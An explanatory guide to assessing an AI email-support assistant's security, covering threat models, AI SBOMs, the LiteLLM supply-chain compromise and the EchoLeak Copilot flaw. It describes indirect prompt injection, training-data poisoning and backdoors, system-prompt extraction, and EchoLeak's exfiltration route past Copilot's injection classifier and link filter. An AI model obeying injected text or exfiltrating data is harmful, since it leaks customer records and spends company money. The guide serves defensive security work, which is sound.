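# How a Product-Security Team Assesses an AI Feature

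## What a security team reviews when a product gains an AI feature

Product security is the work of finding weaknesses that would let an attacker misuse a product, and removing or limiting them before and after release. Many software companies have a specialist team that does this alongside the engineers who build the product. Some products gain features that run on a large language model (LLM), a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next word or word fragment. The same team then has to judge whether such a feature is safe enough to ship. Most of the team's usual methods still apply, but some rely on assumptions about software that don't hold for LLMs.

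### The review of ordinary software

The work starts with a design review, before the engineers have written much code. They describe what the feature will do, what data it will touch and which other systems it will call, and the security team checks that design against the company's security requirements. The review also produces a threat model, a written account of what an attacker might want, how the attacker could get it and what stands in the way. The Secure Software Development Framework (SSDF) from NIST, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, recommends this kind of risk modelling and a running record of requirements, risks and design decisions. Testing follows, partly with automated scanners and partly with people who try to break in. Someone then decides whether to release the feature. After release, when someone reports a vulnerability, the team confirms it, gets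 it fixed, ships an update and looks for the same mistake elsewhere.

*Secure Software Development Framework (SSDF) Version 1.2* (Booth, Ogata and colleagues, 2025), a draft revision of the framework, defines vulnerabilities broadly to include coding bugs, bad configuration settings, incorrect trust assumptions and outdated risk analysis. It also explains why the review begins at the design stage, since reaching the same level of security generally takes less effort and cost when a team starts earlier. For example, a team that learns only a week before launch that a new feature can pay out money has few inexpensive options left.

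A product manager asks the security team whether the feature can ship, usually by a particular date. The security team asks the engineers for a design document, a test system and, later, fixes. Large customers ask the company for evidence that it builds software carefully, and the company asks its own suppliers for the same. NIST's *SSDF Version 1.1* gives buyers and suppliers a common vocabulary for discussing that evidence. With an AI feature, the company is often both buyer and supplier, because it buys a model from one firm and sells the finished feature to others.

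### The support assistant

A hypothetical company sells household goods online and wants an assistant to answer customer email. The assistant uses two models and several other parts. A model is a very large set of numbers, called weights or parameters, that training has adjusted so that the model turns an input into a useful output.

| Part | What it is | What it does in the assistant |
|---|---|---|
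| Hosted model | A model that its supplier runs and that the company reaches over an API, without ever holding the weights | Writes replies and requests actions |
| Open-weight model | A model whose trained parameters anyone can download and run | Sorts incoming tickets by subject |
| Adapter | A small set of extra weights, made by further training (fine-tuning), that changes a base model's behaviour | Fits the sorting model to the company's own categories, using past tickets as training data |
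| Retrieval store | Indexed documents from which the software fetches relevant passages | Holds the help articles |
| Tools | Functions that the surrounding software runs at the model's request | Read customer records, send email, issue small refunds |

Each of these is an AI component, a term that also covers the datasets, the prompts and the software that serves the models.

Suppose a customer writes that a kettle arrived cracked. The sorting model, with its adapter, labels the ticket as damaged goods. The company's software then assembles the context, which is all the text the hosted model receives for one response. The context begins with the system prompt, the developer's standing instructions ("You answer support email for this shop; refunds may not exceed £30"), followed by the customer's email and a couple of passages from the help articles. The hosted model's first output is a request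 to look up the order. The software runs the lookup, adds the customer's record to the context and calls the model again. The next output is a request for an £18 refund, and the one after that contains a reply to send.

An agent is a model that runs in a loop like this, choosing tools and receiving their results in its context. The model only produces text. Ordinary software reads that text, decides whether it is a tool request, and issues the refund, so a team can still put conventional checks there. By the time of the refund, though, the context contains text from the developer, a stranger, the help articles and the customer database in one continuous sequence.

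### Four failures

NIST AI 100-2 is a standard vocabulary for attacks on AI systems. The 2025 edition, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues), classifies attacks on generative models by the attacker's goal and by what the attacker controls, which may be the questions put to the model, the documents it will process, its training data, or its weights. These definitions cover most of what the team has to look for when reviewing the support assistant.

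The team reviews prompt injection first, because anyone with an email account can try it. Prompt injection exploits the way an application combines untrusted input with a prompt written by a more trusted party. In direct injection, the attacker is the system's own user and types the instructions in. In indirect injection, the attacker plants them in a resource that the model will later process. An email to the assistant is indirect, because the model receives it as content to process and its sender has no other access. An attacker could use white text on a white background to tell the model that a supervisor has approved a refund, or that it should attach the last ten orders to its reply. Vassilev and colleagues describe a worse variant for models built into email programs, in which a malicious message instructs the model to send similar messages to everyone in the contact list. This attack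 is plausible here because the support assistant has a tool that sends email.

Poisoning happens earlier, during training. The taxonomy defines it as interference through either the data (data poisoning) or the model's parameters or training process (model poisoning). It can create a backdoor, which is behaviour that stays hidden until a particular trigger appears in the input. A reviewer could easily miss that customers wrote the past tickets, so anyone who has complained to the company has contributed training data for the assistant's adapter. The downloaded sorting model might also already contain a backdoor, and Vassilev and colleagues cite research in which such backdoors survived both fine-tuning by later users and additional safety training. They classify tampering with a retrieval store as indirect prompt injection, because it changes what the model receives but not its weights. It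 makes sense for a reviewer to treat it as poisoning too, because in both cases the first thing to establish is who can write to the data.

The third failure is a model file that runs hostile code. Some file formats for weights can carry program instructions as well as numbers, and those instructions run when software opens the file. An attacker who gets such a file onto a company server doesn't need to influence the model's answers. NIST's index of attacks has no entry for this because the taxonomy covers attacks on the statistical, data-based side of machine learning, and a malicious model file is a conventional software supply-chain attack. Vassilev and colleagues do note that AI systems inherit the weaknesses behind such attacks.

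The last concern is leaked data, which the taxonomy calls privacy compromise. It means unauthorised access to restricted information in an AI system, such as training data, weights or the documents the model can reach. Customer records enter the assistant's context whenever it looks up an order, and an attacker can try to extract them with an injected instruction. The adapter may have memorised names and addresses from old tickets, although these would be hard to extract from a sorter that outputs only a category label. The system prompt can leak as well. In one study that Vassilev and colleagues cite, a small set of fixed queries, including a plain request to repeat every sentence in the conversation, recovered more than 60% of prompts for certain pairs of model and dataset. That figure is from before March 2025 and newer models may resist better, but a company would be unwise to put anything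 in a system prompt that it needs to keep secret.

*A Security-Oriented Lifecycle Model for Large Language Model Systems* (Batzolis, Drosatos and colleagues, 2026) sorts the people who could cause these failures into outside adversaries with no legitimate access, insiders such as data annotators, intermediaries who handle models and software libraries in transit, and end users who abuse an interface they are entitled to use. The scheme synthesizes earlier literature and contains no new measurements. It explains why one control rarely covers everything. For example, a team that filters incoming email still needs another control for compromised model downloads, and signing the model file doesn't protect against a hostile customer.

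### Where ordinary methods fall short

Microsoft (2026) describes how it is extending its secure-development process to AI. It writes that conventional software has clear trust boundaries and that AI systems collapse them. A trust boundary is a point where data passes between parties or systems that deserve different degrees of trust. Unsafe input can enter through prompts, plugins, retrieved data, model updates, stored memory and external APIs. Microsoft gives no figures for this, but the kettle email illustrates it, because the stranger's words and the developer's rules had merged into one text before the model produced anything.

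Security engineers have seen a similar problem in SQL injection. SQL is the language programs use to query databases. Suppose a program looks up a customer by email address, and builds the command by pasting whatever the visitor typed between two quotation marks. A visitor who types `' OR 1=1 --` closes the quotation early, so the rest of the input becomes part of the command and the database returns every customer on file. Parameterised queries prevent this. The program sends the database a command with a placeholder for the address, and supplies the address separately. The command's structure doesn't depend on the address, so nothing the visitor types can change it.

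It was natural to put prompt injection in the same family. tl;dr sec's *How to securely build product features using AI APIs*, an early practitioner's guide, called the two the "exact same type of vulnerability", though it noted that prompt injection is much harder to prevent. Vassilev and colleagues also call the flaws similar, because an LLM does not receive data and instructions through separate channels.

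In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), David C considers the comparison dangerous because an LLM does not separate commands from values as a database does. A database processes the two separately, and a parameterised query enforces that separation. With an LLM, the serving software converts the entire context into tokens (words or fragments of words), and the model predicts which token is likely to come next. A developer can wrap a customer's email in tags and add a rule that text between the tags is only data, but the tags and the rule are also tokens, and they influence the prediction in the same way as the attacker's sentences do. They make an attack less likely to work but cannot rule it out. The same is true of training a model to prioritise the developer's instructions or running a detector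 over incoming text. Detectors that search for known phrases are especially weak because an attacker can keep rewording a request.

These writers agree on the cause but disagree about what the analogy with SQL injection leads an engineer to expect. The NCSC article has the better case, because an engineer who thinks of SQL injection will look for the one correct fix and may believe a vendor who claims to sell it. David C proposes treating the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a privileged program that someone without those privileges tricks into acting on their behalf. If the trick can never be ruled out, the worst case of connecting a tool to the assistant is whatever an attacker could do with that tool, and the design has to keep that worst case tolerable. The argument describes current LLMs and does not rule out a future design that separates the channels;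 David C writes only that the problem may never be fully solved. Some risk will therefore remain after every control is in place, and a company that cannot accept it may have picked the wrong task for an LLM.

Variation between outputs also makes testing harder. A model produces probabilities for the next token, and the serving software usually draws from them with some randomness, so the system can treat the same email differently each time. A single pass on a conventional security test is meaningful evidence, but an AI feature can pass many times and still be vulnerable. Suppose an injected email works once in fifty attempts. Twenty independent trials would miss it about two times in three, while an attacker who sent it two hundred times would have about a 98% chance of succeeding at least once. Testers therefore report an attack success rate, the share of attempts that reach the attacker's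 goal. This rate describes only one version of the system on one day, and Microsoft warns that model updates and new tools now arrive faster than traditional review can handle.

Model weights are also hard to review. In open-source code, an engineer can find and question the line that opens a network connection. A model's weights are billions of numbers, and a backdoor in them may not correspond to anything a person could identify. Vassilev and colleagues caution that organisations may be unable to audit weights in the way they can often audit open-source software. They also cite work showing that an attacker can prepare a model that looks harmless at full precision but becomes harmful after quantization, a routine step that stores the weights as less precise numbers to save memory. Inspecting the full-precision version is therefore not enough. Microsoft accordingly wants training data and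 weights to have the same protection as source code. That is sound advice for weights a company produces itself, but it does little for the sorting model, which strangers trained before the company downloaded it.

Older controls such as access checks, rate limits and logs still apply, and they work on an AI feature much as they do elsewhere. tl;dr sec recommends treating a model's output with the same suspicion as input from a user. For example, if the assistant's output supplies a name for a database lookup, the program should use a parameterised query, as it would for a name typed by a user.

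### Security failures and bad answers

An assistant can also be wrong or rude without any attacker. Vassilev and colleagues leave such failures out of their taxonomy and define an integrity violation as the system misperforming in a way that serves an attacker's objective. Suppose the assistant tells a customer that the returns period is 60 days when it is 30. This is a security incident if somebody altered a help article to produce that answer, but an accuracy problem for the product team if the model made a mistake. The two replies may be identical, so an investigator needs a log of what was in the context to tell them apart. Similarly, an insulting answer to an ordinary complaint is a product defect, but a user who deliberately works around the assistant's restrictions to obtain forbidden output is carrying out what the taxonomy calls misuse enablement.

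The distinction between a model's mistake and a security flaw is less clear once the assistant can use tools. Suppose the assistant confuses two customers with the same name and emails one of them the other's order history. Personal data has reached someone with no right to it, even though nobody attacked the system. The software should have tied the lookup to the sender's verified account, which would also have stopped an attacker. Attackers can also exploit predictable mistakes. tl;dr sec describes how models recommend software packages that don't exist, which lets an attacker who guesses an invented name register it and fill the package with malware. A support assistant that made up the web address of a returns form would give attackers the same opportunity.

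Microsoft's comparison of traditional and AI threat modelling includes harmful outputs and fairness in the threat model alongside security concerns. A narrower scope probably suits a product-security team better. The team can pass merely inaccurate or rude outputs to the people responsible for product quality, and remain responsible for every error that could move money, disclose data or give an attacker something to exploit.

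The team begins its assessment of the support assistant by listing the AI components in a machine-readable inventory called an SBOM (software bill of materials) for AI. It then maps how data moves between the components and chooses which threats to test. It attacks the assistant with injected instructions, restricts what the model can do if it is misled, verifies model files before loading them, and tests data and models for poisoning. It also decides how far to trust each outside supplier. Finally, the team rates its findings, and a named person accepts the residual risk or refuses the release. The team tests again whenever a component changes.

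## Listing the models, data and services in use

The engineers who built the support assistant can list most of its AI components from memory. They are less likely to know about a script that another team wrote last month, or about a dependency of a software package they chose. The security team therefore looks for unreported components itself before starting an inventory.

### Finding components that nobody reported

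A reviewer usually starts with source code, searching the company's repositories for model suppliers' client libraries, the hostnames of their APIs, and model-weight file extensions such as `.safetensors` and `.gguf`. The reviewer also checks the list of packages each program installs, because packages often bring in others, called transitive dependencies, that no engineer asked for. This search covers only code that the company keeps, so it would miss a plugin installed only in someone's editor. FutureSearch's *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026) describes malware that reached FutureSearch as a transitive dependency of a plugin running inside Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI.

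Cloud configuration shows which managed AI services the company has switched on, which accounts may call them, and where it rents the specialised processors that large models need. It doesn't cover cloud accounts that employees opened on their own. Small models are also easy to overlook, because one like the ticket sorter could run on an ordinary server and look like any other program.

Network logs record the outside hosts that company machines contact, so they can reveal a script that calls a model supplier even if nobody saved the script in a repository. Encryption usually hides which model the script called and what data it sent. Laptops on home networks may not appear in the logs at all. Some companies route their model calls through an API gateway, a single service that can log the model name and the calling team, but it can't log calls that bypass it. Neither kind of log would reveal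 the ticket sorter, which makes no outside calls.

Purchasing records, including expense claims, turn up subscriptions that the engineers forgot to mention. They miss free trials and open-weight downloads, which cost nothing.

AI functions inside bought software are the hardest to find. Suppose a routine update adds a "suggest a reply" button to the company's helpdesk product. The vendor's servers now send ticket text to a model supplier, but the company's code, cloud accounts and network logs contain no trace of it. A reviewer must read the release notes, administrator settings and the vendor's list of subprocessors (the firms that handle customer data on its behalf), then ask the vendor. The vendor's answer may be incomplete unless a contract requires a full one.

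Comparing the results of two methods gives a rough estimate of how many components both missed. Suppose code search finds 30 components and network logs show 20, with 12 on both lists. The logs show 12 of the 30 that code search found, or 40%. If the logs show 40% of all components, the company has about 50. The two lists together contain 38, which leaves about 12 to find. Ecologists use this calculation, called capture–recapture, to estimate animal populations. It assumes that the two methods work independently, but a well-run project tends to appear on both lists, which makes the estimate too low. The estimate also excludes components that neither method can detect, such as the helpdesk vendor's model.

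No independent study appears to have measured how complete real AI inventories are. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Driving AI Transparency* (2026) reports that discussion of SBOMs for AI has accelerated in the past few years, but this is poor evidence that teams are using them. Surveys of unreported AI often come from companies that sell tools for finding it, and a team that quotes one of these should label it a vendor survey.

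### The G7 minimum elements

On 12 May 2026 the cybersecurity agencies of the G7 countries published *Software Bill of Materials for AI: Minimum Elements*, which lists 50 elements, grouped into seven clusters, that such an inventory should contain. ANSSI, the French agency, describes it in *Software bill of materials (SBOM) for artificial intelligence* (2026) as guidance on what people can reasonably expect from an SBOM for AI. The guidance is voluntary, and the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group states that it creates no requirements, standards or legislation.

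| Cluster | Elements | What it records | Example from the support assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metadata | 10 | Who made the inventory, when, with which tool and at what stage of the software's life | The security team, using a scanner, after the build |
| System | 9 | Components, data flows, use of data and intended application | Two models, the help articles and the route from email to refund |
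| Models | 13 | Identity, version, producer, hash, training and licence | One entry for the sorter and one for the hosted model |
| Datasets | 10 | Content, origin, hash, sensitivity and licence | The past tickets used to train the adapter |
| Infrastructure | 2 | Supporting software and a link to any hardware inventory | The program that serves the sorter |
| Security properties | 4 | Controls, certifications, the producer's security contact file and known vulnerabilities | Access checks on the refund tool |
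| Performance indicators | 2 | Security metrics and operational measures | Attack success rate and response time |

These elements supplement the general SBOM elements, which still apply because an AI system is also software. The current general list is the *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)*, which CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, published with its partners in July. It calls for every component, including transitive dependencies, but lets an SBOM exclude files that aren't code, so a team that followed only this list could leave out model weights and prompts. The G7 list covers weights but has no element for a system prompt, so a reviewer should record the prompt as a system component with its own version.

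The working group also considered an element for autonomy, meaning how far a system makes decisions by itself. It acknowledged that this could help an organisation judge the impact of a compromise, but decided against a separate element and noted that countries may handle autonomy differently, for example through safety requirements. This leaves a gap for the support assistant, because a model that drafts replies for a person to approve could have the same entries in the models cluster as one that pays refunds unaided.

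### Entries for the ticket sorter and the hosted model

The table below fills in the models cluster for both of the assistant's models and includes the most relevant dataset and infrastructure facts. All names and values are invented. The last four rows go beyond the G7 minimum.

| Field | Ticket sorter (downloaded) | Hosted model |
|---|---|---|
| Name | Quillmark Base with ticket adapter | Fernlea Chat |
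| Identifier | Repository name and commit `4be19c7` | API model name `fernlea-chat-2026-06-11` |
| Version | Base 1.2, adapter 7 | 2026-06-11 |
| Last updated | Base 3 February 2026, adapter 14 August 2026 | 11 June 2026, by the supplier's account |
| Producer | Quillmark (base), support engineering (adapter) | Fernlea |
| Description and lineage | Labels tickets by subject; fine-tuned from Quillmark Base | Writes replies and requests tools; earlier model unknown |
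| Hash of the weights | `9f2c…e1` (base), `07ab…3d` (adapter) | **Unknown** |
| Hash algorithm | SHA-256 | **Unknown** |
| Size and architecture | 400 million parameters, transformer | **Unknown** |
| Input and output | Text in, one of 14 labels out | Text in, text or a tool request out |
| Training method | Described in the model card; adapter fine-tuned in-house | **Unknown** beyond the supplier's summary |
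| Training data | Base: **unknown** beyond the model card. Adapter: 48,000 past tickets, hash recorded, contains personal data | **Unknown** |
| Licence | Apache 2.0 | Supplier's commercial terms |
| External references | Model card | Supplier's system card |
| Serving software | In-house server, with its own package list | **Unknown** |
| *Owner* | Support engineering lead | Support engineering lead |
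| *Permissions* | Write a label on a ticket | Request order lookups, emails and refunds up to £30 |
| *Data it can see* | Incoming tickets | Incoming email, help articles and customer records |
| *Last review* | 2 September 2026 | 2 September 2026 |

A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file, and changing even one byte of the file changes the hash. The company can compute a hash for the sorter's weights but not for Fernlea's, because it never receives the file. Both the G7 group and CISA tell SBOM authors to write "unknown" in that case. The column's other entries are unknown because only the supplier can see how large the model is, what data it was trained on and which software runs it.

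CISA asks SBOM authors to distinguish information they don't have from information they are withholding. The hash is unknown when the company writes the entry, but if Fernlea left it out of its own SBOM for the same model, it would have to mark the value as withheld. The training data in the sorter's entry is also unknown, because downloading a model's weights does not reveal it. The company also can't use a hash to identify who made a file; that requires a model signature.

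The general elements allow one producer for each component, but the G7 group allows several for a model, such as the companies that pre-trained and fine-tuned it. The G7 approach suits the sorter better because a reviewer who finds a fault needs to know whether to call Quillmark or a colleague.

The fields the reviewer adds make the inventory usable in an emergency. The owner field lists the person who can switch the component off. The fields for permissions and visible data show how much damage a compromised component could do, and they cover much of what a separate autonomy element would record. The review date shows whether anyone has looked at the entry since the last change.

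### The same facts in CycloneDX and SPDX

The team needs to store these entries in a form that other software can read. CISA identifies two formats in wide use, CycloneDX and SPDX. In CycloneDX, the sorter is a component of type `machine-learning-model`. CycloneDX's *AI models and model cards* gives the example of a text-to-speech model. The model's record lists its base model as an ancestor under `pedigree`, and its model card points to a separate entry for the training data. In the same way, the sorter's record would list Quillmark Base as the ancestor, and its model card would point to an entry for the past tickets.

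SPDX puts more of this information into relationships between separate records. The sorter becomes an `AIPackage`, and the tickets get their own record under the Dataset profile. The AI profile requires each `AIPackage` to have a relationship to exactly one concluded licence, the one the record's author has determined applies.

The hosted model is awkward to record in both formats. CycloneDX can describe an outside API as a service, and Ecma International, which publishes version 1.7 as a standard, includes services in the standard's scope. But according to the documentation for SBoM, a software library that handles CycloneDX records, a model card may appear only on a machine-learning-model component, so a team that wants to record both the API address and the model card needs two linked entries.

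The difficulty with SPDX is its required fields. *SPDX 3.0 AI Package*, a guide to the format, shows that each model must have a supplier, a version, a release time and a download location. Fernlea Chat has no download location, so the author has to enter a placeholder. The SPDX 3.0.1 specification defines nine profiles, none for online services, although the SPDX website describes a Services profile. SPDX does have an optional field for autonomy, which the G7 group left out.

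Software can hide much of this difference. JFrog's *Understanding ML-BOM in AI Catalog*, a vendor's product documentation, describes a single model record that users can export in either format. A company should probably choose the format that its vulnerability scanner reads best.

### Fixed versions and moving aliases

The version in the hosted model's entry is reliable only if the company's code uses a fixed name for the model. A supplier may accept both a fixed name such as `fernlea-chat-2026-06-11`, which always refers to one release, and an alias such as `fernlea-chat-latest`, which the supplier can point at a newer release at any time. If the engineers use the alias, the model can change without any change to the company's code or SBOM.

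When a supplier moves a model alias to a new release, earlier security tests no longer describe the model that customers use. Suppose the team makes 200 independent injection attempts against the June release and none succeeds. For zero successes in *n* attempts, the 95% upper limit on the attack success rate is roughly 3/*n*, or 1.5% here. If the supplier moves the alias to a new release in September, that limit still applies to the June model, but the team has no measured limit for the new one. The old test cannot show whether the new model resists injection better or follows instructions, including an attacker's, more readily.

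Using the fixed name prevents most of these surprises. The assistant's software should also log the model name that the supplier returns with each response, if it returns one, and raise an alert when that name changes. The supplier could still alter the filters around a model, or store its weights at lower precision, without changing the name, and the company has no hash to detect this. Suppliers also retire old releases, but a fixed name lets the company test the replacement before switching.

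The sorter has a similar weakness if its software downloads whatever is on the repository's main branch. The engineers should specify an exact commit and compare the downloaded file with the recorded hash.

CISA recommends a new SBOM for every software version or update, but concedes that online services change so often that an SBOM for each change could overwhelm both the producer and the operator. For a hosted model, a dated log of names and changes is more realistic than a full SBOM from the supplier each time.

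### Testing the inventory with the LiteLLM compromise

The team can test its inventory by replaying a real incident. LiteLLM is an open-source package that lets a program call models from many suppliers through one interface. On 24 March 2026 an attacker uploaded two malicious versions to PyPI, the public index that Python programmers install packages from. FutureSearch's *LiteLLM Hack* gives the upload times as 10:39 UTC for version 1.82.7 and 10:52 for version 1.82.8.

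*Security Townhall Updates* (Dholakia and Jaff, 2026) describes how the LiteLLM company believes the attacker got in. The company's automated build system ran a security scanner called Trivy without pinning it to a specific version, and a compromised version ran during a scan. All the build steps shared one environment, which also held long-lived passwords for publishing releases. The compromised scanner could read those passwords, and the attacker used them to publish the malicious versions of LiteLLM. An inventory should therefore include build tools, which fit in the infrastructure cluster, as well as the software that ships.

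Accounts of the exposure time differ. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) puts it at about 40 minutes, and FutureSearch counted 46,996 downloads in 46 minutes. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) gives 2 hours 32 minutes and more than 119,000 downloads. PyPI carried out the quarantine, so its timing probably deserves more weight. The download rates are fairly close, at about 1,000 and 800 a minute, which suggests that the totals differ mainly because the time windows differ in length. A team searching its own records should use the widest window. LiteLLM advises anyone who installed or upgraded the package between 10:39 and 16:00 UTC to check.

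Suppose the support assistant calls Fernlea Chat through LiteLLM. The team needs to know whether the assistant ever ran an affected version of LiteLLM, and finding out takes several queries.

| Query | What a match shows | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Search all stored SBOMs for `pkg:pypi/litellm` at 1.82.7 or 1.82.8 | A build contained an affected version | Builds without an SBOM, and old SBOMs that someone overwrote |
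| Search build logs from 24 March for installations of either version | A build or test job installed it, even if the result never shipped | Laptops, and logs that the company has deleted |
| Search computers and package caches for `litellm_init.pth` | Version 1.82.8 reached that machine | Version 1.82.7, which had no such file, and temporary servers that no longer exist |
| Search network logs for the two domains that received stolen data | A machine probably sent data to the attacker | Machines whose traffic bypassed the company's network |

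The package identifier in the SBOM query comes from OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2* (2026), a machine-readable security advisory, so a scanner can run the comparison automatically. The result depends on when the company generated its SBOM. An SBOM made from source code before the build may record only that the program accepts LiteLLM 1.80 or later, while one made after the build records the installed version. Both the G7 and general elements include this stage under "generation context". The company must also keep old SBOMs, because one generated in April would show a clean version even if the March build was infected.

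Searches of build logs need similar care. LiteLLM published scripts contributed by its users for this purpose and advised people to review them before running them. By default, the scripts search only up to 12:44 UTC, more than three hours before the end of the period given in LiteLLM's advice. Their search pattern also allows only one character between the package name and the version, so it finds `litellm-1.82.8` but not `litellm==1.82.8`, the form that the installer uv prints. FutureSearch attributes 8,901 downloads of version 1.82.8 to uv, so the omission could matter.

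How a company installed LiteLLM largely determined its exposure. FutureSearch examined 2,337 PyPI packages that depend directly on LiteLLM and found that 88% had version rules that permitted a malicious release. PyPI estimates that 40–50% of LiteLLM installations fetched the newest version automatically. A lock file lists an exact version and hash for every package, and the installer accepts nothing else, so one made before the attack would have protected the assistant. PyPI warns that `pip freeze`, a common command for listing installed packages, doesn't create a lock file because it omits the hashes. LiteLLM's official container image, a ready-made bundle of the program and its dependencies, was also safe because it used fixed versions.

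PyPI also recommends a cooldown, a setting that makes the installer ignore very new releases. A three-day cooldown would have been more than enough here, since PyPI blocked both versions within hours. A cooldown can delay an urgent security fix, so the company needs a way to make exceptions.

If a query finds a match, the team has to work out which credentials the attacker could have taken. Version 1.82.8 ran its hidden code whenever Python started, including during installation. Version 1.82.7 ran its code only when a program loaded LiteLLM's proxy module. Both searched for SSH keys (used to log in to other machines), cloud credentials, configuration files and environment variables, where programs often keep passwords. FutureSearch found that if version 1.82.8 found a suitable access token, it also tried to read every secret in a Kubernetes cluster (a group of machines that run software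 together).

Many more credentials were therefore exposed than LiteLLM needed. LiteLLM would have used only the API key for Fernlea Chat. If the assistant ran as one program on one server, the malware could also have taken the customer database password, the email service key and the token for issuing refunds. The team can use the permissions field in the hosted model's entry to identify the lookup, email and refund systems, whose credentials it must now replace. The model inventory is less useful for an affected laptop or build server, so the team has to examine the machine itself. LiteLLM advises treating every credential on an affected system as compromised.

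## Mapping data flows and choosing which threats to test

The inventory lists the assistant's parts but doesn't show how text moves between them. A reviewer needs to know whether text from a stranger can reach the tool that pays refunds, and the quickest way to find out is to draw the data flow. AWS's *Threat modeling your generative AI workload to evaluate security risk* recommends following each critical flow from request to response and noting what happens at every component. It also recommends starting from the engineers' existing documents, so that reviewers don't have to rediscover how the system works.

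### Drawing the support assistant

```
Customer or stranger
      |  1. email
=====[A]===== internet / company =====================
      v
Ticket sorter
      |  2. email and label
      v
Assistant software  <-- 3. help articles
      |  4. context       ^  5. reply or tool request
=====[B]===== company / Fernlea ======================
      v                   |
Fernlea Chat -------------+

Assistant software
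      |  6. tool request
=====[C]===== model's text / company systems =========
      v
Lookup, email and refund tools
      |-- 7. customer record, back into the context
      |-- 8. email or payment, out across boundary A
```

The double lines are trust boundaries. Boundary A is the ordinary edge of the company's systems. At boundary B, customer data leaves for Fernlea's servers, and the company cannot verify how Fernlea produced the text that comes back. Boundary C separates that text from systems that can read records and spend money. Engineers often omit boundary C because the company owns the software on both sides, but the conventional checks on tool requests belong there.

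Arrow 7 carries the customer record, parts of which customers typed themselves. A reviewer might mistakenly trust the record because it comes from the company's own database. Whether text can be trusted depends on who wrote it, regardless of which server stores it, so for every arrow that leads into the context, the reviewer lists the people who can write what it carries.

| Party | Text that party can put into the context |
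|---|---|
| Anyone with an email account | Subject line, display name, message, attachments and quoted earlier messages |
| Registered customers | Names, addresses and delivery notes in the customer record |
| Courier firms | Tracking updates that the shop's software copies into the order |
| Help-article authors | Articles in the retrieval store |
| Support staff | Notes on the customer record |
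| Developers | The system prompt, tool descriptions and error messages |

Fernlea may add its own instructions, which the company can't see. The ticket sorter also adds a label, but an attacker who controlled the label could only choose among 14 fixed values, whereas a delivery note has room for a paragraph of instructions.

AWS also wants the team to write down its assumptions, including how the feature proves its identity to the systems that hold the data. The riskiest assumption in this design is that the sender of an email owns the order it mentions. Anyone can type somebody else's order number, and sender addresses are often easy to forge.

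### Tracing sources to sinks

A source is anywhere an attacker can put text into the system, and a sink is an action or output that can cause harm. The assistant has six groups of writers (sources) and three tools (sinks), which makes 18 pairs. A new group of writers would add three pairs, and a new tool would add six. The reviewer doesn't need a row for every pair, but should be able to explain why any omitted pair is harmless or duplicates another.

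| Attacker | Entry point | Action reached | Harm | Existing control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anyone with an email account | Message text | Refund | The company pays for an invented complaint | The refund software rejects amounts over £30 |
| Anyone with an email account | Message text | Order lookup, then reply | A stranger receives another customer's record | None: the lookup accepts any order number |
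| Anyone with an email account | Message text | Email to other customers | Fraudulent messages arrive from the shop's real address | None: the tool accepts any recipient |
| Registered customer | Delivery note | Refund or email | The same losses, through text that a mail filter never scans | The £30 limit |
| Someone with a stolen editor's password | Help article | Reply | Customers receive a false returns link | A second person approves edits |
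| Past complainant | Old tickets in the adapter's training data | Ticket label | Staff overlook certain complaints | None |
| Anyone with an email account | Very long or repeated messages | Calls to Fernlea Chat | A large bill and slow replies | Ten calls per ticket |
| Intruder at Fernlea | Model output | All three tools | Any of the losses above | The £30 limit |

The last column should contain only controls that still work when the model is misled. If the £30 limit existed only as a sentence in the system prompt, the entry would be "none". Even an enforced limit may cover less than it seems to. This one applies to each refund, so an attacker who repeats the request twenty times can take £600.

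AWS writes each threat as a sentence that names the attacker, what they need, what they do, the result and the assets harmed. The second row would become "A stranger with an email account can send instructions that make the assistant look up another person's order and email it out, which discloses personal data and harms the confidentiality of customer records." A tester can turn that sentence into a pass-or-fail test.

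To save time, the team can start with eight tests instead of testing all 18 pairs, because all the text ends up in one context. It can attack each of the three tools once by email, the easiest way in, and then check whether text from each of the other five groups reaches the context unchanged. This assumes that the model treats an instruction the same way in a delivery note as in an email. It may not, so the most harmful pairs deserve their own tests.

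### EchoLeak

Microsoft 365 Copilot, the widely used assistant built into Word, Outlook and Teams, once had a path much like the one from an email to another customer's record. Goldman (2025), in *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked*, reported that the start-up Aim Security spent about three months reverse-engineering Copilot. In January 2025 Aim found that an outsider could extract a company's internal data by sending an employee one email. Aim named the flaw EchoLeak, and vulnerability databases list it as CVE-2025-32711.

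Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, reconstructed the attack from public reports, without reproducing it. The data crossed four boundaries:

1. From the internet into the company. The attacker's message contained no malware, only text, so ordinary mail security had little reason to stop it.
2. From the mailbox into the context. When the employee later asked Copilot a work question, its retrieval system put the email alongside internal files. Microsoft had a classifier for injected instructions, but the email read like a request to its human recipient and the classifier missed it.
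3. From the model to the employee's screen. The model's answer included an image whose web address contained confidential data. A filter removed outside links, but it failed to recognise one way of writing them.
4. From the screen back to the internet. The employee's software loaded images automatically. A browser policy restricted it to approved domains, but one approved Microsoft Teams service would fetch other addresses on request, and it passed the data on.

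The press called this a "zero-click" attack because the employee didn't have to open a link. Goldman writes that Copilot reads incoming mail in the background, while Reddy and Gujral describe it fetching the email only when the employee asks a question. A team should find out which way its own assistant works, because a test that sends the email and waits could miss a flaw that appears only when someone next asks a question.

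Microsoft tried a first fix in April, found related problems in May and completed the repair on its own servers that month. Customers did not have to install anything, and Microsoft told Goldman that none of them had been affected. Little is public about what Microsoft changed. Reddy and Gujral mention that it now strips embedded images and the overlooked link format from incoming external content, and that it reportedly added options to restrict Copilot's use of external messages. *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), a record from the Spanish cybersecurity institute INCIBE, classifies the flaw as command injection and rates its severity 9.3 out of 10.

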